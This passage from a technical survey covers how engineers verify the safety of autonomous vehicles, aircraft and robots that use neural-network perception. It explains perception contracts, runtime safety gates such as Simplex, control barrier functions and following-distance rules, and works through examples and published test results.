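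The hardest conditions to enforce are those that no sensor measures. A car generally cannot measure how slippery the road is until its tyres begin to slip. Hsieh, Li and colleagues write in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that designers may not even know all the environmental factors that affect a camera image, let alone how each affects it. A manufacturer can write "no black ice" into the domain, which may settle who is to blame after a crash, but the car can enforce only conditions it can measure. The manufacturer could instead require an air temperature above 3 °C, but that would exclude many dry winter roads and still allow some frozen bridges.

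### Perception contracts

A detection range describes only whether a network detects a pedestrian, but the network can detect her and still estimate her distance incorrectly. A perception contract specifies which estimation errors the system can tolerate and remain safe.

Recall the loop xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e))), with perception h, controller g and physics f. Let I be an invariant, meaning a set of safe states that the system must never leave. A perception contract assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates such that:

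if x is in I and z is in M(x), then f(x, g(z)) is in I.

The estimate z may be quite wrong, as long as the resulting command keeps the system inside I. Suppose the network satisfies the contract, meaning that h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state x in I and every environment e in the domain. Then a system that starts in I stays in I after one step and, by induction, after every later step.

This splits the problem into a part that engineers can prove and a part they can only test. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues explain in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) that a solver can check the condition on f and g because both are explicit formulas. But nobody can prove that the network conforms, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which state.

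The braking car is a one-dimensional example. It drives at 20 m/s, needs 43.3 metres to stop, and brakes as soon as the estimated distance to a pedestrian is 50 metres or less. When the pedestrian is 43.3 metres away, the overestimate can therefore be at most 6.7 metres, or about 15%. At longer distances, a larger overestimate is harmless if a later picture corrects it in time.

The real tolerance is a little smaller, unless the half-second delay already includes the wait for the next picture. At ten pictures a second, the car moves 2 metres between pictures, so the last useful one may come when the pedestrian is 45.3 metres away. The largest tolerable overestimate in that picture would then be 4.7 metres.

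Underestimates make the car brake early, which is safe for the pedestrian but not for the traffic behind. If engineers add a rule that the car must not brake for anyone more than 70 metres away, the contract must also limit underestimates to 20 metres for a pedestrian just over 70 metres away. The tolerances also depend on speed. At 14.6 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop and can tolerate an overestimate of 25 metres. At 22 m/s it needs 51.3 metres, so even a perfect estimate would trigger the brakes too late.

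A contract on distance covers a missed pedestrian only if engineers treat "no detection" as an estimate of infinite distance, which violates any such contract at the critical distance. The published case studies mostly avoid this problem because their networks estimate a position relative to a lane, a crop row or a runway that is certainly there.

### Learning contracts from images

Contracts in two or more dimensions are difficult to write by hand. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues constructed approximate contracts for a small electric car that uses the LaneNet network to keep to its lane. The car ran in a simulator at 2.8 m/s, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the possible positions and headings into cells and, in each cell, fitted a line that predicts the network's average estimate from the true state, which captures any systematic bias. They then used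 a solver to find the estimate closest to this average that would make the car break its invariant, and drew a ball around the average just small enough to exclude that estimate.

Every estimate in the ball is safe by construction. With the finest division, the network's output fell inside the ball more than 90% of the time in several cells. Surprisingly, the worst results came when the car was centred and pointing straight ahead. This happened because the invariant required that the car's tracking error never grow, and when the error is almost zero, any mistake by the network makes it grow. A looser invariant, which only required the error to stay below a fixed limit, removed this problem. It did not help when the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, because the car was actually in danger there.

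Astorga and colleagues replaced the balls with more flexible shapes. In their method, a learner proposes a contract, in the form of a decision tree, that includes all the safe estimates seen in the training images. A solver then searches for an estimate that satisfies the tree but would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the list of forbidden examples and proposes a new tree. One of the resulting trees, which would probably be very hard to write by hand, applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and turned slightly towards it. It consists of four inequalities that combine the errors in distance and heading.

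The lane-keeping test used 24,144 simulated images and 40 regions of position and heading. In 30 regions, no training image led the controller to break the invariant, and the method found a contract for every one of these regions when it used the more detailed of two sets of features and speeds between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. In the other 10 regions, some images did lead the controller to break the invariant, and the method found contracts that excluded the bad estimates. For a farm robot that drives between rows of maize 0.76 metres apart, the method similarly found contracts in all 25 regions.

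They then tested the contracts on new simulated drives. For the car, with the same features and a constant speed, the contracts correctly sorted 99.9% of estimates into safe and unsafe in the safe regions, but 88.6% in the other regions. For the robot, they sorted 100% and 99.5% correctly. The contracts thus did worst for the car near the lane's edge, where a wrong verdict would do the most harm.

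A contract can catch perception errors that a developer would miss by only checking whether the car stays in its lane. In one test image, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the car appeared to be in the left one. This mistake did not break the invariant at low speed but would have at higher speed, and the contract rejected the estimate in both cases. A developer can therefore find a dangerous perception error during a slow, uneventful drive if a second, accurate sensor records the car's actual position.

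### Landing an aircraft, and shrinking the domain

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) determines the environments as part of its result, whereas the lane-keeping research fixed them in advance. It studies a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and heading. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

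Their algorithm first learns a contract from images taken across all the lighting conditions under study. It then computes the reachable set, which contains every position the aircraft could reach if each estimate could take any value the contract permits. If part of this set lies outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with the largest errors and learns a new contract. If the whole set lies outside, it reports a counterexample.

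After 12 rounds, it arrived at a range of light levels and sun angles in which the reachable set stayed inside the boxes. The range excluded most dim light. It also excluded a patch of nearly normal light with the sun at an angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare washed out the runway markings. With the sun at the same angle and less ambient light, the system worked. Setting a minimum brightness and a maximum sun angle separately would therefore have either included the glare or excluded good conditions.

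Simulations agreed with the calculation. All 30 test landings inside the range stayed in the boxes, while 8 of 10 outside it did not. For a drone flying through gates, the same method computed a range of fog and light. All 20 flights inside that range succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

### Lyapunov perception contracts

Besides staying within bounds, the aircraft should return to its glide path after a disturbance. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends contracts to this kind of stability.

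Some proofs of what perception must deliver use a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that works like stored energy. If V always falls while the system is outside some target region, the system must end up in that region. Suppose an aircraft is x metres to one side of its path and corrects at a rate equal to its estimate x̂, so that its sideways speed is −x̂. Take V = ½x². Its rate of change is −x·x̂, which is negative whenever x̂ has the same sign as x. At 10 metres off the path, the estimate can be wrong by almost 10 metres and the aircraft will still move the right way, but at half a metre off, an error of one metre can send it the wrong way. No camera is accurate enough to make V fall all the way to zero, so the method requires only that the aircraft reach a region around the path.

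A Lyapunov perception contract for a set of environments E and a target region X* is a map M from true states to sets of estimates with two properties:

- Conformance: for every state x and every environment e in E, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: outside X*, V falls at least at a rate W(x) > 0, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

In symbols, correctness means ∇V(x)·f(x, z) ≤ −W(x) for every z in M(x), where f now gives the rate of change of the state. Together the two properties imply that the real system, with its real network, converges to X* in every environment in E. Earlier contracts, based on invariants, are a special case.

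The algorithm that finds the contract also finds the operating domain. It starts with the full range of environments and samples images from it. One regression gives the centre of M(x), the network's typical estimate at each state, and a second gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the sampled estimates. The algorithm divides the state space into a fine grid, and a tool called CROWN computes a guaranteed upper limit on the rate of change of V in each cell. If this limit is negative in every cell outside X*, the contract is correct, the algorithm stops, and the current set of environments is the operating domain. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the set towards a nominal environment, such as full daylight without snow, and repeats the procedure. With fewer difficult images, the radius gets smaller and the check becomes easier to pass.

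For the landing system, the target region corresponds to an error of less than 3.6 metres, a figure Li and colleagues took from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The controller gets the aircraft's position from the camera and its orientation from gyroscopes. Li and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated images with varying light and sun angle, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with different levels of darkness and snow added. For both sets of images, it found a contract and a domain in which the system is stable, and the domain was again irregular in shape.

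An aircraft that starts inside the target region is guaranteed to stay there, because V falls as soon as it strays outside. One that starts further away is guaranteed only to get there eventually. Li and colleagues required V to fall by at least 0.001 per second. An aircraft 10 metres off its path has V = 50 and must get down to 6.48, which would take about 12 hours at that minimum rate, while the approach lasts less than four minutes. The real system surely converges much faster, but the proof does not show that it converges before touchdown, whereas the shrinking boxes of 2023 did impose a deadline.

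### Controllers built around the error

All these contracts start from the true state, which is not available to a moving car or aircraft. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) instead presents inverse contracts, which take an estimate and return a set that probably contains the true value. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces similar sets. The braking car could use such a set directly. If the estimate is 49 metres and the set runs from 41 to 57, the car should brake at once, because 41 is less than the 43.3 metres it needs.

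Sun and colleagues trained an inverse contract on 5,000 measurements from a real quadcopter that uses a camera to find its landing pad. In tests, the true position fell outside the predicted set less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. It landed safely with a controller that used the predicted sets but failed with one that used the raw estimates.

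In *Seeing is Believing*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues learn a compact description of each camera image, with an error bound that depends on the state. They then optimise the controller to respect its constraints for every error within the bound. Because the bound is tighter in some places than in others, the controller may first move to where it can get better information. They observed no constraint violations in simulations of a car, a quadrotor and a humanoid robot, and they also drove a real ground vehicle from its onboard images. Even 100 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The closely related *VISION-SLS* (2026) states that the proof holds "under calibrated uncertainty bounds".

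### Bounding the images themselves

The contract methods learn their error bounds from samples. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids sampling by calculating which images the camera could produce. Older methods for checking neural networks test whether the output stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount. Small pixel changes are a poor model of the physical world, because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel a great deal.

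Estornell and colleagues instead divide the scene into objects. In one of their examples, the objects are two linked, swinging arms. If the first arm is at an angle between 45 and 50 degrees, its image is a picture of the arm rotated by some angle in that range. From this they calculate upper and lower limits on each pixel's brightness, combine the limits for the two arms, and pass the result through the controller's network and the equations of motion. This gives a region that is guaranteed to contain the next state, and repeating the calculation gives the regions for later steps.

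This guarantee is firmer than one from a contract learned from samples, because it covers every possible image. However, the method works only in very simple worlds. It handled three standard toy problems, with images of at most 100 by 100 pixels. Computing limits on the pixels for a single step of the linked arms took 26 seconds, and the regions grew looser with every step. The method also requires an exact rule for drawing the scene from the state, which does not exist for a street.

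Another way to relax the problem is to prove that an accident is improbable instead of impossible. Li and colleagues (2023) discuss work by Păsăreanu and colleagues that represents the system as discrete states with a probability for each transition. Watson and others (2025) verify systems with neural perception one scenario at a time, and Estornell and colleagues also place this method among those whose guarantees hold with high probability.

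A calculation of what perception must deliver is far too optimistic if it treats errors in successive pictures as independent, since a crouching worker or a dark coat can cause errors in all of them.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the guarantees from their learned contracts are meaningful only if the images in service follow the same distribution as the samples. They varied light and sun angle in a simulator, but a real runway also has skid marks, fresh paint and puddles. They took the drone's samples along its planned route, so a gust that pushes it off the route takes it to positions they didn't sample. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their share of conforming estimates as the probability that the car is safe. The two would match only if the car in service encountered each position and lighting condition as often as it appeared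 in the samples.

The equations of motion can be wrong as well. The lane-keeping proofs use a textbook model of a vehicle that never skids, and the landing proofs leave out wind. If the road has half the assumed grip, the braking car's stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 43.3 to 76.7 metres. Braking at 50 metres is then much too late, even though every distance estimate satisfies the contract.

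The theorems require every estimate to satisfy the contract, but the algorithms aim only for a chosen share of estimates to do so. For the landing aircraft in 2023, this share was 90%. With about 40,000 sampled images, Li and colleagues could be 99.9% confident that the true share was at most one percentage point below the measured one. In the 30 test landings, 98.6% of estimates conformed, and about 14 estimates per landing broke the contract. Strictly, the theorem therefore did not apply to a typical landing. The aircraft still stayed within its boxes, presumably because the errors were brief and later estimates corrected them. This is good evidence that the system is robust, but it comes from the simulations and not from the proof. The 2025 paper has the same gap, since its soundness theorem needs every estimate to conform and its sampling result guarantees only that a share of them do.

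Solver checks do not always prove safety. Astorga and colleagues' solver sometimes returned false counterexamples because of rounding. When it returned only false ones, they accepted the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that this is technically not a proof. Bounding the error in the state estimate is a larger difficulty, and methods that correct commands during operation, such as control barrier functions, also need that bound.

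### Where a missed hazard costs most

Contracts treat all violations alike, but to decide where better perception would prevent the most harm, a developer also needs to know how often each situation arises and how bad a failure would be. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a probabilistic model for this purpose in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*. They divide the operational design domain into eight conditions, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They took the rates at which cars move between conditions from recordings of human drivers.

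They then made the perception system overlook hazards with a fixed probability in one driving condition at a time. Serious accidents increased most when the system failed during fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving through them. At low speed, failures at intersections caused a larger increase than failures between them. If the system overlooked one hazard in 1,000 in every condition, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving, just over a year nonstop, was about 0.1%. If it overlooked one in 10,000, the probability was about 0.01%.

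Failures in choosing how to respond looked worse. With perfect perception, and such failures occurring at a rate of one in 100,000 per hour in each hazardous condition, the probability of a serious accident over the same period was 1.2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends most on the software that decides what to do, including any safety monitor attached to it.

That comparison makes a generous assumption about perception. In the runs that isolated perception failures, the car always detected an overlooked hazard after a short delay, and no accident could happen in the meantime. During fast driving between intersections, the delay averaged 0.8 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 16 metres in that time, more than a third of its stopping distance.

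The ranking of conditions is more believable than the comparison, because the same assumption applies to every condition, though the length of the delay differs. But the ranking covers only collisions between vehicles. The model contains no pedestrians and counts every accident below 15 m/s (54 km/h) as minor. An impact at that speed is often fatal to a pedestrian, so a developer who wants to protect pedestrians would have to rerun the model with different hazards, and slow driving in towns might well rank first.

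## Proofs about gates on braking, steering and motion

A proof based on a perception contract covers one controller, so a developer who retrains the planning software has to redo the proof. With an actuation gate, engineers instead prove that a small mechanism between the software and the brakes keeps the system safe whatever the software commands. They can change the software without redoing this proof. The gate needs correct information about the world and a safe action to substitute for the one it blocks.

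### Interlocks

Some gates need no software. Agrawal (2025), in *Architectures for Safe Autonomy*, gives the example of Elisha Otis's lift brake of 1854. If the cable breaks, a leaf spring snaps outwards and grips the shaft. Similarly, factories protect people from fenced-in robots by running the motor current through a switch on the fence door, so that opening the door breaks the circuit.

Engineers call such a device an interlock. Its safety argument is short because the device depends on one physical fact, such as the tension in a cable or the position of a door. A good design also stops the machine if a wire breaks. But no switch can detect a pedestrian stepping into the road, and an interlock acts without regard to context, as the one on the Tupolev's thrust reversers did in Moscow.

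### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in 2001 for systems whose main controller is worth keeping but too complicated to verify. The main controller normally runs the system, a simpler, verified controller serves as a fallback, and a switch chooses between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, applies the same idea to perception.

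The safety argument uses the set R of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The system starts in R. The switch passes on a command only if every state that the system could reach before the next check lies in R. Otherwise the fallback takes over and, by the definition of R, keeps the system there. By induction, the system never leaves R. The argument holds for any unverified controller, including a neural network or a faulty program.

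The switch has to act before the last recoverable state. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs 33.3 metres to stop if its brakes immediately slow it at 6 m/s². If the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the unverified controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the switch must act when the gap is 36.4 metres. If it checks every 0.5 seconds, it must act at 48.9 metres.

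Bansal and colleagues' proof holds only if the check is sound, every recoverable state has a safe action, and the safety layer stays within the conditions for which engineers verified it. Working out R is also difficult, because a set fixed at design time has to allow for the worst conditions, which makes the switch intervene early, while recomputing it during operation takes processing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches and allows several fallbacks, so that one can take over where another would fail. Its check took 0.03 milliseconds on average, but a proof has to use the worst case, which was 4.13 milliseconds within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

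### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM covers it in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (current edition 2021). ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind and sees it as a way to accept functions "that have been difficult to certify using traditional methods".

The ASTM standard distinguishes two limits. The predefined bounds mark the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing them means the gate has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds and starts the recovery. The designer has to set it far enough inside the bounds to cover every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, but close enough to them to keep false alarms acceptable. ASTM also warns against "chattering", in which control flips rapidly between the main function and the fallback.

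The guarantee holds only within the system's coverage, which ASTM defines as

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

D_M contains the states in which some monitor reliably detects misbehaviour, and D_RF contains the states in which some recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. Detecting misbehaviour in a state where no recovery function works adds nothing to the coverage.

The unverified part can be a person, such as the pilot of a US Air Force F-16, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system takes control only when a crash is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

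### A rule for following distance

A switch needs a precise rule for when to act. For cars, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The model guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. The car can still be hit, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from running into it.

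The rule for following another car assumes the worst that these assumptions allow. The lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the car's own speed, u the lead car's speed, ρ the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time, b the car's own braking and B the lead car's hardest braking.

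In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The following car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The four terms are 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 metres, and the minimum gap is 43.2 metres. The table shows how this gap changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 43.2 m |
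| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Lead car could stop instantly | 68.2 m |
| Response takes 1.5 s | 83.4 m |

The last row shows what it would cost to add a one-second wait before braking, like the one in Uber's test car.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof is another induction. If the following car is ever as fast as the lead car, it stays at least as fast, because it brakes less hard. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both points. With several cars around, the gate computes an acceleration limit for each and applies the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of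 travel.

The guarantee fails if the lead car brakes harder than B, the assumed maximum. The formula doesn't determine how much risk is reasonable. A very large B makes the assumption almost certainly true but produces a car that blocks traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose B and similar values.

### Control barrier functions

A switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function instead limits commands gradually. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and allow only commands that satisfy

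dh/dt ≥ −α·h

for some positive constant α. This lets h shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. It can fall no faster than h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. A filter checks each command and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

For a car, h cannot simply be the distance to an obstacle. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that a system may satisfy a purely geometric limit now and have no command left that prevents a later violation. A fast car one metre from a wall is an example. A better choice is the gap minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/(2b). For a stationary obstacle, the barrier condition then limits acceleration to

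b·(α·h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, a car with a gap of 53.3 metres may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 43.3 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 metres it must brake fully. Doubling α would let it hold its speed until 43.3 metres and then brake more sharply.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports that when the acceleration limits are tight, there can be times when no command satisfies every condition. In its simulations, the drone passed obstacles with at most a millimetre to spare, which satisfies the mathematical conditions but leaves almost no room for sensing errors.

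A filter can also treat unmapped space as an obstacle. In *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots*, Paudel, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave a drone one barrier around mapped obstacles and another at the edge of the mapped area. The second barrier keeps the drone from treating space its camera has not yet covered as empty, but an obstacle that the map wrongly shows as free space still has no barrier.

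### Checking the way out

With gatekeeper, which Agrawal developed with Dimitra Panagou at the University of Michigan, the robot always has a complete escape plan. At each update, the algorithm simulates candidate trajectories that follow the normal plan until a switching time and then follow a backup controller to a place where the robot can stay safe. It looks for the latest switching time that keeps the whole trajectory safe. If it finds one, the robot commits to the new trajectory. Otherwise the robot keeps the old one, which the algorithm has already checked in full.

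Kim and colleagues compared gatekeeper with two other filters in a simulated corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The robot could move at only 1.5 m/s, but it could hide in a side pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot followed its normal controller 87.5% of the time and reached its goal. It followed that controller 55.3% of the time with model predictive shielding, which considers switching to the backup manoeuvre only at the next update, and 28.8% of the time with a barrier function built from that manoeuvre. With both of these filters, the robot stayed safe but kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal.

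The difference arises because an escape may be impossible in a tenth of a second but available a few seconds later. To find the later escape, gatekeeper had to predict up to 22 seconds ahead, which is easy when the obstacle moves at constant speed and much harder when it is a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three filters depend on the backup controller and the model's accuracy.

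### Distance from a robot arm

Industrial robots that work near people without a fence can follow a separation rule from the specification ISO/TS 15066. The robot must stop before a person could reach it. In simplified form, the required distance is

S = w·(T + T_s) + r·T + B_r + C + Z

Here w is the person's speed, r the robot's speed towards her, T the system's reaction time, T_s the robot's stopping time and B_r its stopping distance. C allows for a hand reaching past the point where the sensor first detects the body, and Z for errors in measured positions.

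S is 1.09 metres for a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a stopping distance of 0.15 metres and 0.2 metres for C and Z together. If the network may need eight more pictures to find the person, at ten pictures a second, S rises to about 3.2 metres, which would rule out much close work.

Unlike the following-distance formula, this rule has an explicit term, Z, for measurement error. Z allows for small errors in a person's measured position, but not for the sensor failing to report the person at all.

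### When the gate shares the controller's errors

All these rules assume that the gate's information about the world is correct. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 18 m/s, but perception reports 20. The gate still computes a minimum gap of 43.2 metres, so it accepts gaps shorter than the 47.9 metres required. If the lead car brakes as hard as the rule allows when the gap is 43.2 metres, the following car hits it at about 6.2 m/s (22 km/h), even though it followed the rule throughout. The planning software uses the same wrong speed, so it cannot be relied on to leave a larger gap. If perception misses the lead car, the gate does not apply the formula to it.

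The main objection to putting a gate behind learned perception is that the proof covers bad decisions but not bad information passed to the gate. Bansal and colleagues prove a version of it. If a processing step feeds both the learned obstacle detector and the gate that guards it, a fault in that step can corrupt both, and the original guarantee against detector faults no longer holds. They therefore do not let the gate use anything upstream of the detector.

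Running a second copy of the same software would not help. *GURU* (2026) describes how the nuclear industry treats faults shared by identical copies as the main threat to redundant control systems, and uses different designs to defend against them. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that a Simplex safety case must also cover shared power, processors, memory and timing.

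ASTM requires the recovery function to use only "assured" data, but wrong data can still reach it. An input manager in ASTM's architecture takes unassured data, checks it for valid ranges and consistency, and passes it on as assured. These checks would catch a compass reading of 400 degrees, but they would probably miss the error if a network steadily and wrongly reported an empty road.

The most direct way to make a gate independent of learned perception is to give it separate sensing. In Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Bansal, Sha and others, the gate uses lidar (distance measurement by laser) and a geometric algorithm with no learned parts. It doesn't need to distinguish a pedestrian from a post. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least k·x + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This condition also yields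 a maximum safe speed.

Perception Simplex brakes too often because it does not know where the lanes are. In simulated runs with an obstacle in the next lane that the learned driving system failed to detect, that system alone finished its route every time, but with Perception Simplex it finished only one run in ten. Bansal and colleagues' new design lets the gate use the learned system's lane markings, so that it only releases the accelerator for obstacles in a neighbouring lane. This raised the completion rate to seven in ten. When the undetected obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system alone always hit it, and both gated versions always stopped.

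They justify the exception by arguing that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. This is the weakest part of their argument, because one end-to-end network produces both outputs and an error in its shared layers could affect both. If such an error hid an obstacle and misplaced the lane boundary, the gate might only release the accelerator. They acknowledge that their guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. It also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, although the learned system uses lidar too.

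Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise call for at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours and argue that redundancy makes this target testable with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Their argument depends on the subsystems failing independently. If each of two subsystems fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one subsystem's failures coincide with failures of the other, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate.

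**Measurement-robust barriers.** *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) keeps the shared state estimate but adds a margin to the barrier condition to cover the estimate's worst error. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined such margins with backup manoeuvres and tested the result on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

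Suppose a robot that sets its own speed must stay at least 0.35 metres from walls, with α = 1.5 per second. At an estimated distance of 1 metre, the ordinary rule lets it approach the wall at up to 0.98 m/s. If the estimate may be wrong by 0.2 metres, the robust rule allows only 0.68 m/s. The robust rule also requires a passage to look at least 1.1 metres wide, instead of 0.7, so the robot may refuse a doorway it could safely pass through.

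The method needs a trustworthy error bound, which the 2020 paper derives from how densely the training data cover the current situation. But no finite margin can compensate for an obstacle that the network does not detect.

**Conservative bounds.** The gate can also assume the worst plausible reading. If the lead car's speed may be overstated by 2 m/s, the gate can subtract 2 m/s from every reading and keep a gap of 47.9 metres at 20 m/s. Because the assumed error is small, the flow of 5-metre cars falls only modestly, from about 1,500 to 1,360 per lane per hour.

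For some quantities, an error in either direction is unsafe. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, simulated a racing car whose safety filter used an incorrect estimate of grip. At a true friction coefficient of 0.92, the car left its corridor in 43% of runs when the estimate was 0.20 too high and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low. The overcautious corrections caused by a low estimate could themselves push the car out. On a slippery surface, overestimating grip was clearly worse than underestimating it.

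### What the gate can fall back on

The fallback determines how large the recoverable set is. For most robot arms, the fallback is to stop and hold still. MammoBot, whose arms support a patient, is an exception.

A car can also stop, but a motorway lane is a dangerous place to do it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking gently at 3 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, and the stationary car then depends on following drivers to notice it. Pulling onto the shoulder is better, but the car has to find the shoulder, perhaps just after its cameras have failed. One solution, based on the same logic as gatekeeper, is for the car to always keep a plan for stopping on road it has already checked. Somebody may still move into that space while the car is stopping. Automatic emergency braking avoids part of this problem because it acts only when a collision is close, and the driver remains responsible for the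 rest of the journey.

Unnecessary interventions are also more harmful when the fallback is disruptive. In Kim and colleagues' motorway simulation, the car's own lane was clear and the fallback was a lane change past another vehicle. Gatekeeper never used the fallback, but the other two filters made the car change lanes unnecessarily.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its recovery function has to keep it flying, which requires working engines, working control surfaces and knowledge of speed and attitude. The function might make the aircraft climb, circle or head for a landing site, but a person or an automated system must still land it. The F-16 system returns control to the pilot, who may still be unconscious.

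### Tests on hardware

Sahin and colleagues ran the most demanding of the recent tests, on a full-size electric car. They told a professional driver to steer out of a marked corridor. The filter changed 84.1% of his commands to keep the car inside, often reversing his steering near the edge. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, at speeds up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations up to about 0.99 g. The filter relies on a neural network that approximates the recoverable set, and Sahin and colleagues say they have not certified it.

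The test leaves out shared perception errors, because the car got its position from precise satellite navigation. On the car, the researchers varied the assumed grip only between 0.80 and 1.00, inside the range in which their simulations had found no failures. With a self-driving controller, lap times under three versions of the filter differed by at most 3.1%, so the tracks a filter had trained on made little difference to speed. They report no lap without a filter, so how much the filter slows the car remains unknown.

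*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes an earlier test of such a filter in more ordinary use, with a driver trying to race a full-size car around an oval. The filter corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians near the edges and mostly did not intervene on the straights.

Paudel and colleagues' drone built its map from an onboard camera, so their test included sensing errors. The filter intervened in 6.7%, 14.4% and 14.7% of control steps in three flights, and the drone touched nothing. But h became negative, which their proof rules out. In one flight the drone came within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, closer than the required 0.35, leaving 3 centimetres beyond its radius. The barrier around unmapped space failed in all three flights. Its lowest value, −0.97, means the drone was about 0.7 metres inside the unmapped area. The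 proof assumes that the map is fixed and the drone follows its commands exactly, but a real map shifts as the drone corrects its position estimate.

The ground robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) had a milder form of the same problem. Its safety value sometimes fell slightly below zero, but extra padding around the obstacles prevented collisions. Without the filter, the best planner succeeded in seven of ten obstacle layouts. In *FastBridge* (2026), a drone completed four flights without a collision, and its filter found a permitted command in 4,091 of 4,092 steps. Commands were up to 153 milliseconds old. In these tests, safety depended on the extra margin as well as the barrier condition.

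Simulation gives a clearer measure of lost performance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) simulated 1,000 races per filter. A filter designed only to avoid collisions kept the car safe in 98.2% of races but allowed about one overtake per race. A filter that also accounted for the goal of getting ahead kept the car safe in 98.0% of races and allowed 9.6 overtakes per race. Much of the performance lost to a gate may therefore come from a crude rule rather than from safety itself.

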